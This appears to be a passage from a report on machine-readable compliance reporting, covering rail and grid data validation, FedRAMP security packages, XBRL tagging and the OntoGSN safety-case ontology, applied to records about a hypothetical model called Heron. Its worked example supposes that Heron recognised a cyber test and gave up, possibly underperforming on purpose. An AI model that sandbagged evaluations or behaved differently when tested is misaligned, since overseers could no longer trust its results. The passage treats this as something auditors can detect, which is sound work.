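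Merging graphs can also hide a gap in one of them. Chiem Dao and colleagues found two Swiss operators whose graphs overlap on the same sections of line. One includes a reference that the other lacks, so the merged graph passes. Conversely, if the two give conflicting values for the same section, each graph passes alone because it contains one value, but the merged graph fails because it contains two.

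As a remedy, Chiem Dao and colleagues tested an extension of SHACL called SHACL-DS on the register. It lets a rule specify which graphs to check and which graph must supply a given fact. The first of their two designs combines each operator's graph with ERA's reference graphs and checks each combination separately. The second checks each operator's graph by itself, and any rule that needs reference data specifies which ERA graph to use. Only the second design stops a code that an operator made up from passing as an official one.

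The number of violations depends heavily on which graphs the validator sees:

| Data checked | Violations |
|---|---|
| 44 operators' graphs and four ERA reference graphs, merged | 1,217,993 |
| Each operator separately, with access to the reference graphs | 1,250,354 |
| All 56 graphs in the register, merged | 2,770,068 |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from repetition, because an error in shared data appears once for every operator that holds it. After the researchers removed duplicates, the totals differed by 27. This is the net result of one shape producing 1,200 more errors in the separate checks and two others together producing 1,173 more in the merged check. Nobody can say which result is right, because ERA's documentation does not fully specify whether operators should be checked together or separately.

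The last row is more worrying because merging all the graphs adds only about 50,000 triples to some 33 million but more than doubles the violations. The extra graphs include other versions of the ontology and code lists, which may contradict one another. A regulator that published only the total could report either 1.2 million or 2.8 million violations from the same operators' data, depending on whether it included those graphs.

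Separate checks also make errors easier to fix. Each entry in the report identifies the operator's graph it came from, so ERA can tell which manager to notify. The faster design took about nine and a half minutes on average, slightly less than ordinary SHACL, though this may not hold for other software. One of the three researchers works for ERA and helped write its ontology, which probably made the test realistic but means the assessment of the register was not independent.

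### How grid operators exchange models

A fault on one country's grid can overload lines in the next, so operators have to plan together. ENTSO-E's *2026 Standard Vetting Interoperability Test (SV-IOP)* (2025) describes the organisation as an association of 39 transmission system operators from 35 countries. These companies run high-voltage grids. Each operator builds a model of its own grid at a given time, and software merges these into a common grid model.

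The operators exchange the models under the Common Grid Model Exchange Standard (CGMES), which uses RDF written as XML. A model consists of several linked files. One describes the equipment, another gives the assumed switch positions, generation and demand, a third shows how the parts connect, and a fourth contains the calculated voltages and flows. Every object has a globally unique identifier, so the second file can set the output of a generator that the first file describes.

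Grid models are also legally subject to quality control "to ensure their completeness and consistency", a requirement quoted in a common grid model methodology from NESO, Britain's energy system operator. The operators responded with a rulebook that all of them approved, according to ENTSO-E's *Quality criteria for individual grid models* (2017).

### Eight levels of checking

ENTSO-E's *Quality of CGMES Datasets and Calculations for System Operations* (2020) sets out the rulebook's eight levels. Later editions have changed individual rules, but the 2020 edition shows how far such checks can go beyond the form of a file. Software applies the levels in order:

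| Level | What the software checks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File names and packaging | The file name gives the wrong source for the model |
| 2 | Syntax and header of each file | The XML is malformed |
| 3 | Values within a file | A generator has an unrealistic power rating |
| 4 | Whether the files make a complete model | A file refers to an object that none of the files describes |
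| 5 | Agreement between the files of a model | Two files disagree about how a machine operates |
| 6 | Signs of trouble for the calculation | A voltage looks artificial |
| 7 | Agreement with neighbours and reference values | Power exchange does not match the agreed schedule |
| 8 | Whether the calculation reaches a plausible result | The calculation finds no solution |

The early levels resemble the checks on Heron's record. Level 4 also tests completeness across files, because a well-formed reference may point to something that none of the files contains. ENTSO-E compares such a reference to a broken web link.

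Level 7 compares statements from different parties. Two operators may report slightly different figures for the same thing because their software rounds differently, so the rulebook recommends a tolerance of 0.05%. Under that rule, 1,000 and 1,000.4 megawatts agree, but 1,000 and 1,001 do not. ENTSO-E chose the tolerance by looking at which real models triggered the rules.

At level 8, software tests the model by running a power-flow calculation on it. The calculation starts with estimated voltages and adjusts them until the power entering each point of the network equals the power leaving it. If the adjustments do not settle down, or converge, something is wrong with the data, the settings or the method. No SHACL shape can replace this step, because the fault may lie in a combination of thousands of values that each look reasonable.

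Under the rulebook, errors at levels 1 to 6 should block publication of a model, but errors at levels 7 and 8 should not. ENTSO-E's stated principle is to reject data only if later steps cannot process it or if it would harm them. The exception for levels 7 and 8 is probably also practical, since a mismatch between neighbours' models does not show which model is wrong, and rejecting both would leave a gap in the merged model.

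People still have to decide what counts as an error. In April 2020 the rulebook's editors upgraded several rules from warnings to errors and relaxed others. The 2020 edition states the conditions in English, so programmers have to turn them into software. gridDigIt, which publishes validation software, offers SHACL versions of some later rules but describes the set as incomplete.

ENTSO-E itself publishes SHACL rules for the newer CGMES 3.0, and others can reuse them. The *LTDS Subset of CGMES Constraints Descriptions* (2024) from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, applies a selection of these rules to the network data in British companies' long-term development statements. Ofgem could therefore use an existing vocabulary and existing rules instead of creating its own.

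### The 2026 interoperability test

Even when a standard seems clear, two programmers can implement it in incompatible ways. ENTSO-E has therefore held tests since 2010 in which software suppliers and grid operators try out draft standards together. Its *CIM Conformity and Interoperability* lists six tests for the grid-model standard up to 2016, and two more in 2024 and 2025 for an extension called the Network Code profiles.

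ENTSO-E (2026) scheduled the next one for the week of May 11, 2026, in Brussels, after weekly calls that began in February. It concerned coordinated security analysis, in which operators work out whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line or power station and which remedies they would use. The profiles extend the basic grid model with data for this analysis, including lists of possible failures and remedial actions.

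The plan was to test a draft of version 2.5 on detailed use cases, using realistic data and an invented grid that anyone can download. Participants would propose changes to the draft and help prepare a later scheme for certifying software. ENTSO-E later published the test report and approved version 2.5 on September 10, according to its *Common Grid Model Exchange Standard (CGMES) Library*.

Approval of the draft does not show that every operator's software can now run the analysis. ENTSO-E warns that its existing certificates cover only certain functions and are not proof that a program meets all the needs of a particular business process. A certificate for AI safety software would need a similar warning, since a program could read and write every term in the ontology correctly and still be of little use to an auditor.

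### What made these cases work

In both industries, dozens of organisations describe complex systems in a shared vocabulary, which AI developers have not done. Four features might explain the difference: measurable physical objects, a legal duty, a single maintainer for the vocabulary, and a calculation that exposes bad data.

Physical objects help because measurement can settle disputes about them. If two records give different lengths for a tunnel, somebody can measure it. But the rail register had over a million violations even though it describes physical infrastructure. The grid cases fit this explanation only partly, because many grid models describe the next day and so contain forecasts of demand and generation, which operators can check only afterwards. A developer could likewise compare a prediction about Heron's next version with later test results. Settling whether Heron has "dangerous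 laboratory skill" would be much harder, because experts disagree about what to measure.

The legal duty seems to have mattered most for getting operators to supply data at all. Networks in the rail register range from graphs with fewer than 1,000 triples to graphs with over 10 million, and the smallest operators seem unlikely to have learned a new data format for their own benefit. The law has been less effective at producing good data or keeping to a timetable. ENTSO-E's library labels one version of CGMES as the version for the common grid model's launch in 2021. Yet ENTSO-E's *System Operation European Stakeholder Committee* (2025), a set of slides from December 2025, reports that a slow data platform was still limiting the readiness of the process. Some regional services that depend on the models have launch dates of 2030 or later.

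ENTSO-E (2025) reported that a test session that May merged all 32 individual models that operators had published, so the format was not the main obstacle by then. An AI regulator that required RDF might likewise find that agreeing on a vocabulary was quicker than building a system everybody could rely on.

A single maintainer prevents two companies from using one word for different things. ERA is the maintainer for rail, while ENTSO-E and the International Electrotechnical Commission share the role for grids. Users can still confuse different versions, however. The rail register held three copies of the ontology in two versions, and ENTSO-E approved or agreed four releases of the Network Code profiles between September 2025 and September 2026. Grid operators also have to deal with both CGMES 2.4 and the newer 3.0. A maintainer therefore has to state which version each check uses and keep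 old versions available so that people can still interpret old records.

Only the electricity side has a calculation that exposes bad data. If an operator omits a major line, the merged model may fail to converge or may show flows that engineers know to be impossible, which gives other operators a reason to complain. The rail register's route check is a weaker test. A false current limit could make the software approve an unsuitable train or reject a suitable one, and someone would notice the error only by comparing the answer with the real line. Heron's record is closer to the rail case, because a false test score produces a normal-looking release decision.

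Even the power-flow calculation can't reliably show whether the data are correct. It can converge when the model contains a wrong value, and it can fail on a sound model if the settings are unsuitable. Two operators using different settings can therefore disagree about whether the same model works. ENTSO-E's December slides list misaligned tool settings among the main difficulties, and operators responded by agreeing on five standard sets of settings.

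## What mandated digital reporting shows about adoption and data quality

Rail and grid operators supply RDF because the law requires them to describe their networks, and engineers mostly agree on what a track or a transformer is. AI safety documents contain more prose and judgement. So do the security plans of cloud services that sell to the US government and the annual reports of listed companies, both of which regulators have tried to turn into data.

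FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services, describes the format for security plans, OSCAL, as a data model that people can write in common text formats for structured data (XML, JSON or YAML). The format for annual reports, XBRL, attaches a tag from a published list to each figure. Neither format is an OWL ontology and neither system uses an OWL reasoner, so they provide no evidence on whether OWL's logic would help an auditor. But a company moving from prose to any structured format has to rework its old documents, choose a term for each item and pay for software, and these tasks caused trouble in both systems.

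### Security plans that nobody sent as data

A cloud provider that wants federal customers submits a package describing its security, which agencies use to decide whether to adopt the service. For decades the main document was the system security plan, which explains how the provider meets each of a long list of security controls. For control AC-07, for example, the provider sets a limit on failed login attempts and writes a paragraph about how its systems enforce it.

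Such plans have a poor reputation even inside the government. FedRAMP recalls that in 1990 the standards institute NIST reviewed an early batch and could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP considers the plans of early 2026 barely better than NIST's 1998 template, with one person still writing the answers by hand and another reading them.

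NIST and FedRAMP developed OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, to put this material into a standard structure. In OSCAL, AC-07 has an identifier and the login limit has its own field, so software could list every service that allows more than five failed attempts. According to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), version 1.0.0 came out in 2021 and FedRAMP received its first OSCAL submissions in 2022. FedRAMP also published software for checking submissions. For each fault, it gave the matching item on the reviewers' checklist, an explanation and the place in the file.

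In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations under Rev5, its established route to certification, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. FedRAMP was also piloting a faster route, 20x, which required machine-readable material. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP signals acceleration of requirements for machine readable packages* counts 26 submissions in the first phase, of which FedRAMP authorized 12. None of the formal participants in that phase used OSCAL either, although they could evidently produce structured data in other formats and chose to do so.

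FedRAMP describes a "chicken or the egg problem" in which agencies had no reason to buy software for files that nobody sent, and providers had no reason to prepare files that no agency could read. It also says that industry showed little interest. But according to the OSCAL Foundation, FedRAMP's own programme office shut down OSCAL in 2025, so the programme probably bears some responsibility for the lack of submissions. Users told the foundation that OSCAL was too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. They valued its flexibility but complained that it made the format ambiguous.

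### From the January proposal to the June rules

In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed requiring structured data for Rev5. From September 30, it would reject any new package that was not in an approved machine-readable format, with no exceptions. Existing services would have to convert at their next annual assessment, and any that had not converted by September 30, 2027 would lose their certification.

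The proposal did not require OSCAL. Any five certified providers could agree on their own public format and ask FedRAMP to approve it. FedRAMP argued that one universal format was unnecessary because software can convert between structured formats. Software can convert a file's layout, but if one format has a field for "high risk" and another has a field for "severe risk", somebody has to decide whether they mean the same thing before a program can convert one to the other.

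Most public comments expressed deep concern about the difficulty of converting years of manual documents, and nearly all commenters wanted more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), published on March 25, relaxed the proposal on several points. Only services in Class D, the class for the most sensitive uses, would have to supply comprehensive machine-readable data. Other services would supply some machine-readable data and write the rest as lightly structured text instead of Word and Excel files.

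The final version, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, came out in late June and changed the plan again. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) replaces the traditional security plan with a record that every provider in Classes B, C and D must supply both as JSON and in a human-readable version.

| Stage | Structured data required under Rev5 | New applications | Existing services |
|---|---|---|---|
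| January proposal | Whole package, all providers | September 30, 2026 | First annual assessment after September 30, 2026 |
| March notice | Whole package for Class D, part of it for the others | May 1, 2027 for Class D, January 1 for the others | Annual assessments from November 1, 2027 |
| June rules | JSON record for Classes B, C and D | January 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027, with a grace period |

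The June rules therefore require a full JSON record from Class B and C providers, who could have written most of their material as text under the March notice. The rules also take effect earlier for existing services and for new Class D applications. However, they require only "short and simple high-level summaries" for each security control. According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, all grace periods end on February 1, 2028, when any service that does not follow the rules loses its certification.

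OSCAL remains mainly as a requirement on government agencies. FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to have tools that can read and write both OSCAL and JSON. Providers must send JSON that fits FedRAMP's own templates, which FedRAMP calls "lightweight and flexible", so an agency may pay for OSCAL software but receive very little data in that format.

The Rev5 duties have not yet started, so nobody knows how good the data they produce will be. The 20x route is further along. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened it to providers generally this summer, and Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at Class C in November. This shows that a company will produce structured data when it can't get the certificate without it, although the certificate concerns the security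 of a cloud service and has no bearing on whether an AI model is dangerous.

### A valid file with nothing in it

FedRAMP publishes a schema for the new record, which is a template that software uses to check the form of a JSON file, much as SHACL shapes do for RDF. The version that FedRAMP (2026) released in June left most of the content as free text. Under that template, a provider could answer a rule about cryptography like this:

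```
{
  "frrID": "CMU-CSO-UVM",
  "frrImplementation": [ "We take cryptography very seriously." ]
}
```

The first field identifies the rule and the second explains how the provider follows it. The schema requires both fields but accepts any text as the explanation. The written rule also requires an independent assessor's findings, but the schema makes the field for them optional, so a file without them still passes validation.

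A provider's file would pass even with an empty list of FedRAMP requirements, because the schema requires the list but sets no minimum length for it. A SHACL validator accepts an empty graph for a similar reason. FedRAMP had also placed the conditions for each entry under a label that the JSON Schema standard does not define. Validators that follow the standard ignore unknown labels, so they would not have enforced the conditions.

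The English rules and the schema also disagreed about the status of a control. The rules allow five values, including "Planned" and "Not Applicable". The schema listed three, and only "Implemented" and "Partially Implemented" appeared in both lists. A provider who wrote "Planned", as the rules allow, would have used a value that the schema did not list.

FedRAMP fixed some of its mistakes quickly. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that it corrected two misspelt field names on July 1 and further schema problems two weeks later. Several corrections to the rules followed public reports of faults from users. A regulator of AI developers would need a similar process for reporting and correcting faults, because a mistake in a shared schema affects every company that uses it. It would also need to state whether the English text or the schema prevails when they conflict.

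People still assess the service, and the provider remains accountable for the accuracy of its package, so this doesn't mean that providers can get certified with empty files. But a regulator that measured success by the number of valid files would be counting some that contain almost no information.

### System data and written narrative

Putting a paragraph in JSON still leaves it as prose, so FedRAMP wants providers to replace written narrative, where feasible, with what it calls deterministic telemetry. FedRAMP defines this as verifiable data, taken directly from an authoritative source, that represents a factual and reproducible observation of a system.

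For example, an employee might write in March that the service locks an account after three failed login attempts. If an engineer turns the lock off in April, the sentence stays in the plan until somebody rereads it. With telemetry, a program records the limit from the login server every day, so a reviewer can see the date it was removed.

FedRAMP's definition of machine-generated data excludes the output of generative AI, on the grounds that it is not a factual record of a system's state. Without this exclusion, a provider could have a language model write hundreds of paragraphs about its controls and call them machine-generated data.

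The new rules push 20x providers much further towards telemetry than Rev5 providers. A Class C 20x provider must include daily figures for its security measures, covering up to the past year where available. FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026) requires 20x providers in Classes B to D to update their packages at least every month, every two weeks or every week, depending on the class. Under Rev5 the interval is six months or a year, which FedRAMP calls "the absolutely poorest worst case for horrible customer experience". FedRAMP has also relaxed some 20x requirements. In October it began recommending, rather than requiring, that Class B providers supply past figures.

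Automation has not removed the need for prose. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, finds that most are only partly automated. Its assessors review scripts and code live, then write a detailed account of what is automated, what is not, and whether the results are accurate. A number from a login server, for example, is useful only if someone has checked that the program reads the right server.

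Heron's developer could use telemetry to fill in much of its record. The test software could write the date, the tools it allowed, a fingerprint of the exact model weights and the total score, so nobody would have to enter them by hand. The software could not produce the argument that the practice networks in the cyber trial were easier to attack than real ones, because that is a judgement about how the test relates to the real world.

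FedRAMP's definition also fits AI tests less well than it fits login settings. A setting stays the same until somebody changes it, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Heron might solve 12 tasks on Monday and 14 on Tuesday. The log of each run is a factual record, but repeating the run may not reproduce the score. If the developer uses another language model to grade the answers, as many do, the grades would seem to fall outside the definition. An AI regulator would probably have to accept such grades, but it could require the developer to label them and name the model that produced them.

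### Tags in company accounts

Financial regulators have much longer experience with compulsory tagging. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that require companies to report their financial statements in XBRL, the eXtensible Business Reporting Language. A company tags each figure with its meaning and details such as the currency and period. Software can then collect one item, such as revenue, from thousands of annual reports. The published list of standard tags is called a taxonomy.

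A company can choose the wrong tag and still produce a technically valid file. Suppose a toolmaker, Linden, spent €12 million on wages last year and €3 million on pensions. It tags only the €12 million as "employee benefits expense", a standard tag that should cover both. The file is still valid because the tag exists, the value is a number, and the currency and year are correct. A rival spent the same amounts but applied the tag to its full €15 million. An analyst's software would therefore show Linden spending 20% less on staff than the rival.

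Software could catch the mistake if Linden also put the same tag on its own €15 million total, because the file would then give two values for one item. If Linden left the total untagged, nothing in the data would look odd, and somebody would have to read the words beside the figure to find the mistake.

Errors of sign and scale can be just as easy to miss. Accountants often print costs in brackets, as in "(12)". If Linden's staff copy this as minus 12 under a tag that expects costs as positive numbers, the software reads the cost as a gain. If a table is headed "€ millions" but the tag lacks the instruction to multiply by a million, the software reads a wage bill of €12 million as €12.

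European regulators find mistakes of this kind every year. XBRL International's *ESMA takes stock of corporate reporting enforcement across the EEA* (2026) summarises the 2025 results from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national enforcers. They examined the tagging of 613 companies and took action in about 80 cases (13%). Most of the actions required the company to correct its future filings. Common faults included wrong or overly broad tags, inconsistencies between the main statements and the notes, and untagged figures. Wrong signs and scales appeared in a minority of a smaller group of 88 companies.

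The 13% is not an error rate for European companies in general, because enforcers may have picked filings that looked suspicious, which would raise the figure, or let small errors go, which would lower it. It does show that trained staff still find faults worth acting on even where the standard terms have settled accounting definitions. "Dangerous laboratory skill" has no settled definition, so one developer might apply a standard tag for biology tests to a multiple-choice quiz, while another applies it to a month of supervised laboratory work.

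### Custom tags and comparison

The SEC lets a US company create its own tag only if the taxonomy has no appropriate standard tag, not merely because the company prefers a different label. Software can easily count the custom tags in a filing. Deciding whether a standard tag would have served is harder, because somebody has to compare the meaning of the item with the meanings of the standard tags.

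The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) brings together several years of staff analysis of custom tags in annual reports. The average rates for 2017 to 2020 were:

| Type of company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Accelerated filers | 18% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Non-accelerated filers | 21% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Smaller reporting companies | 16% | 16% | 17% | 19% |

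The first three categories run roughly from the largest companies to the smallest, and a smaller reporting company can also belong to one of them. Rates fell for most groups in 2021, held steady in 2022, and fell again for most in 2023 and 2024. But more than ten years after the rules came in, companies were creating about one tag in five themselves.

The SEC has acknowledged that custom tags could make companies harder to compare. If two annual reports each have 100 tags and 20 in each are custom, software can match at most 80, and only where both companies report the same item. The custom tags probably cover what is most unusual about each business, which may be what an investor wants to know.

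Some companies seem to use custom tags out of carelessness. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that US companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create them. Heavy users were also more likely to receive comment letters, in which SEC staff question a filing, and they used a smaller share of custom tags after receiving one. These are associations, so weak controls may not be the cause. But they suggest that a regulator could use the share of custom terms to decide, with little effort, whose filings to read first.

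Banning custom tags would probably make things worse. The same study found that custom tags reviewed by the SEC made reports more informative for investors. Without custom tags, a company with an unusual item would have to use the nearest standard tag or leave the item out, and overly broad tags are already a common fault in Europe. European rules take a middle course called anchoring, in which a company links its custom tag to the closest standard one. An analyst who does not recognise the custom tag can then still tell what kind of item it describes.

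RDF and OWL handle anchoring well. If Heron's developer invents a class for protein-design trials, it can declare it a subclass of a shared class for biology trials:

```
ex:ProteinDesignTrial  rdfs:subClassOf  shared:BiologyTrial .
```

A reasoner then includes the new trials whenever an auditor asks for all biology trials. The link's accuracy depends on the judgement of the person who made it, and ESMA found anchoring problems among the same 88 companies. AI developers would probably need custom terms more often than accountants do, because they keep inventing new tests. A regulator could review the custom terms each year and add the most widely used ones to the shared vocabulary.

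ESMA recently put its tagging requirements for sustainability reports on hold because the EU is simplifying and revising the underlying reporting standards. A taxonomy written before those revisions might have included tags for disclosures that companies no longer had to make. Safety reporting for frontier AI is even newer, which is a reason to start with the few reporting items that are unlikely to change, such as model versions and test dates.

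### Who pays

FedRAMP decided in March not to build or run software to help providers produce the data. It estimated that doing so would take several years and require a budget increase of three to five times or more. It left the job to industry and expects non-profit groups such as the OSCAL Foundation to supply templates and help with the transition.

Providers therefore bear most of the burden. Schellman reports that the documentation format is what slows their move to 20x. The firm has a commercial interest because it sells assessments, but the public comments on the January proposal contained much the same complaint. Providers also have to keep a version for human readers. Inline XBRL, a newer variant of XBRL, reduces this work by placing the tags inside the readable report, so a company maintains one document instead of two. A developer could tag the text of a system card similarly.

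Some of the spending may be useful only briefly. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, just over five months after its JSON rules start to apply to them. The Consolidated Rules expire by the end of 2028, and providers will have to adapt to whatever replaces them.

More than 500 cloud services hold Rev5 certificates, so a software company that builds a good conversion tool has plenty of potential customers. Only a dozen or so developers have published frontier safety policies. They can afford to build their own tools, but if each does, their records may be hard to combine. Outside auditors have less money and would need software that reads every developer's records. Funding one shared set of tools at the start would probably cost a regulator less than reconciling a dozen private formats later.

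Standard requirements can also discourage providers from doing more than the minimum. FedRAMP used to assign many of the values in its security controls, such as how often a provider must carry out a check. It found that almost no provider tried to exceed them. If a rule required a check every 30 days, providers promised one every 30 days, even if they might run it daily in their commercial service. In its June rules, FedRAMP removed the vast majority of these values, and providers must now choose and record their own.

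An AI regulator would face the same choice over the number of attempts a model gets at each test task. If it required ten, developers would probably run exactly ten, even if a model's abilities only became apparent after a hundred. It could instead let developers choose the number and require them to report it. Auditors could then compare companies and ask a company that ran only three attempts why it did so.

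## Writing a safety argument as a graph

Heron's record so far links test results to claims with a single property, `ex:supports`. In a safety case, the claim that Heron cannot break into a well-defended network also rests on smaller claims, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them, and a critic can object to any of these. If the record names each part separately, software can find everything that depends on a failed assumption or a disputed test.

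GSN already names the parts of a safety argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation and advises the people who write, read and approve such arguments. OntoGSN translates that standard into OWL.

### From diagram to ontology

A GSN diagram uses a different shape for each part of an argument. A goal is a claim. A circle, called a solution, refers to a piece of evidence. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes how smaller goals add up to a larger one. An oval marked "A" is an assumption, a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and an arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of".

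Momcilovic and colleagues turned each shape into an OWL class and each arrow into a property, and kept the standard's own definitions. Their January 2026 version has 20 classes, 11 properties that link one thing to another, and 25 that hold a value, such as whether a goal is true. According to fortiss, the German research institute that publishes the ontology, a user gives each goal and solution an identifier, adds its text, and then links the parts. Part of Heron's cyber case might look like this:

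```
ex:G1  a  gsn:Goal ;
    gsn:statement    "Heron cannot break into a well-defended network." ;
    gsn:supportedBy  ex:G2 , ex:G3 .

ex:G2  a  gsn:Goal ;
    gsn:statement    "Heron lacks the skill to break into the practice networks." ;
    gsn:supportedBy  ex:Sn1 ;
    gsn:inContextOf  ex:A1 .

ex:G3  a  gsn:Goal ;
    gsn:statement    "The practice networks are easier to attack than real ones." .

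ex:A1  a  gsn:Assumption ;
    gsn:statement    "Heron tried its best in cyber trial 7." .

ex:Sn1  a  gsn:Solution ;
    gsn:refersTo     ex:CyberTrial7 .
```

The last line connects the argument to the test record, so a reviewer can start at the main claim and follow links down to the trial's date and model version.

Nothing supports G3 in this record. OntoGSN comes with SPARQL queries for engineers, domain experts and auditors. One lists the lowest-level goals that have no evidence, so it would find G3. Another lists evidence more than 180 days old, and a third lists the goals that a particular objection affects. The developers demonstrated the ontology on a case about the robustness of language models, so their example of an objection is "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

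These queries can miss relevant records. The jailbreak query searches the text of each objection for the word "jailbreak", so it would not find an objection that reads "users can talk the model out of refusing". The query for old evidence looks for a date under the property `published`, but in the January 2026 version, `published` is a true-or-false property of whole arguments. For a record that follows that version, the query would find no date and return an empty table, just as it would if all the evidence were recent.

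The ontology also specifies which parts an arrow may join. A goal can be supported by another goal, a strategy, a solution or a module (a self-contained piece of a larger case), but not by an assumption. Suppose someone wrongly draws a support arrow from goal G1 to assumption A1. The documentation does not declare that assumptions cannot also be goals, so an OWL reasoner reports no error and infers that A1 is both an assumption and one of the permitted types.

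### When an assumption fails

OntoGSN adds 51 if-then rules to these classes and properties. They use SWRL, a rule language that extends OWL. This one deals with assumptions:

```
Assumption(?A) , valid(?A, false) , inContextOf(?B, ?A)
    ->  valid(?B, false)
```

Suppose an auditor reads the transcripts of cyber trial 7 and finds that Heron wrote "this is probably a test" before giving up. The auditor marks A1 as not valid. The reasoner then finds that G2 is in the context of A1 and marks G2 as not valid too.

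If the auditor finds nothing suspicious and marks A1 as valid, the rule does nothing. OntoGSN has no rule that makes a goal valid when its assumption is valid. Heron may have performed as well as it could on networks that were far harder than the developer thought, so a valid assumption is no evidence that the claim is true.

The effect of G2's failure on the main claim, G1, depends on what else people have entered. Only one rule carries "not valid" upwards from a goal to the goal it supports, and it applies only if another support is explicitly marked valid. If somebody has marked G3 as valid, the failure of G2 makes G1 not valid. If nobody has assessed G3, G1 receives no flag, although half of its support has failed. G1 also receives no flag if both G2 and G3 fail.

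The developer could attach A1 to the main claim instead. If A1 were false, the main claim would then become not valid. So would G3, because another rule passes a goal's assumptions down to all the goals beneath it, even though the difficulty of the practice networks has nothing to do with whether Heron tried. An auditor therefore has to check where the developer placed each assumption as well as whether it holds.

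### What one true report proves

The rules on evidence go further than those on assumptions. If a solution is true, the reasoner marks whatever it directly supports as true. The report of cyber trial 7 is accurate (Heron completed none of the forty break-ins), so the reasoner concludes that Heron lacks the skill to break into the practice networks. If the developer had drawn the arrow from the report straight to G1, the reasoner would conclude that Heron cannot break into real networks. Experts would dispute that step, but the rule allows it because it doesn't account for how strongly evidence supports a goal.

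Above that level, OntoGSN has no rule for inferring that a goal is true because the goals beneath it are true, so a person has to decide whether G2 and G3 together establish G1.

The reasoner marks a goal as false if a solution that supports it is false. If somebody had invented the results of trial 7, that would only remove a reason to believe that Heron lacks the skill, but the reasoner would mark G2 as false, which means that Heron has the skill. If G2 had one true report and one false one, the reasoner would mark it as both true and false. The documentation does not limit a goal to one of these values, so the reasoner would not report a contradiction.

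Each rule has an English explanation, but these explanations are not always reliable. In the January 2026 documentation, six consecutive rules each have the explanation that belongs to the next rule in the list. For example, the explanation for the rule that identifies top-level goals is about circular arguments. An auditor has to read the formal version of a rule to know what the software does.

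### Objections that arrive later

OWL is monotonic, which means that adding a statement never undoes an earlier conclusion. A conclusion has to hold in every arrangement of the world that fits the statements, and a new statement can only rule out some of those arrangements. Everyday reasoning is not monotonic. For example, it is reasonable to believe that Heron lacks the skill after forty failures, and to stop believing it when somebody shows that Heron recognised the test.

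OntoGSN deals with this by adding flags and leaving the old conclusion in place. A critic enters an objection as a goal or solution of its own and links it to its target with the property `challenges`. Four rules then apply:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| A true goal challenges an item | The item is in doubt |
| A goal with a developed argument challenges an item already in doubt | The item is defeated |
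| A valid piece of evidence challenges an item | The item is defeated |
| An item is defeated | The item is not valid |

Suppose an auditor enters the goal "Heron recognised the trial as a test", marks it as true and points it at G2. The reasoner then marks G2 as in doubt. Once the auditor works out the supporting argument and records that the goal is no longer undeveloped, the reasoner marks G2 as defeated and not valid.

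Under the second rule, the doubt and the developed argument can come from different objections. One critic might enter a true objection with no argument behind it, and another might enter a detailed objection that nobody has shown to be true. The two objections together would defeat G2.

G2 now has the flags "true", "in doubt", "defeated" and "not valid" all at once, because the accurate trial report still makes it true. Software that looks only for true goals would list it. A safer query leaves out anything with an objection:

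```
SELECT ?goal
WHERE {
  ?goal  a         gsn:Goal ;
         gsn:true  true .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?goal  gsn:inDoubt   true }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?goal  gsn:defeated  true }
}
```

If somebody adds an objection and runs the reasoner again, G2 drops out of the results.

A good answer to an objection should restore the claim, but the flags don't do this automatically. Suppose the developer shows that Heron wrote "this is probably a test" just as often in trials where it succeeded. The developer enters this as valid evidence against the auditor's objection, and the reasoner marks the objection as defeated. But G2 remains in doubt, because that doubt came from the objection's "true" flag, which is still there. Somebody has to remove the flag, delete everything the reasoner inferred, and run the reasoner again on what is left. This is much easier if the developer keeps inferred statements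 in a separate named graph. The developer and auditor may well disagree about whether the answer justifies removing the flag.

Two further details look like mistakes. First, the ontology defines a defeater as equivalent to "a goal or a solution", so an OWL reasoner classifies every goal in the case as a defeater, including the developer's main claim. A reviewer can find the objections by searching for the `challenges` property instead. Second, the rule for objections to the step between two goals, such as the step from practice networks to real ones, adds a new strategy at the disputed step and gives it support from "another goal". The rule doesn't specify which goal, so as written it would connect the strategy to every other goal in the case. It also marks the objection itself as not valid.

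Other logics handle exceptions directly. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software for Assurance 2.0, a version of CAE that includes defeaters. Its reasoner, s(CASP), can apply rules with a built-in exception, such as "accept the claim if there is evidence for it and no defeater stands against it". Adding a defeater withdraws the claim until that defeater is itself defeated, and nothing has to be deleted. However, the reasoner treats any objection that nobody has entered as nonexistent, so a developer with few critics would have many accepted claims.

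### How far the developers tested it

OntoGSN reports running a scanner for common ontology faults and fixing some of the faults it found. An OWL reasoner found no contradictions in a sample case, and the rules were tried out in a second program. The list of questions was also written as SPARQL queries, and ontology engineers and safety specialists gave comments.

Finding no contradictions is weak evidence when the ontology lets a goal be both true and false. None of the tests measured whether an auditor finds more faults in a graph than in a document. OntoGSN's developers have not translated their rules into SHACL, and fortiss has left out some practical additions to stay close to the GSN standard. The developers asked to be added to the Safety Critical Systems Club's list of GSN tools, and in that request they describe a free package with a web interface for building and testing new features.

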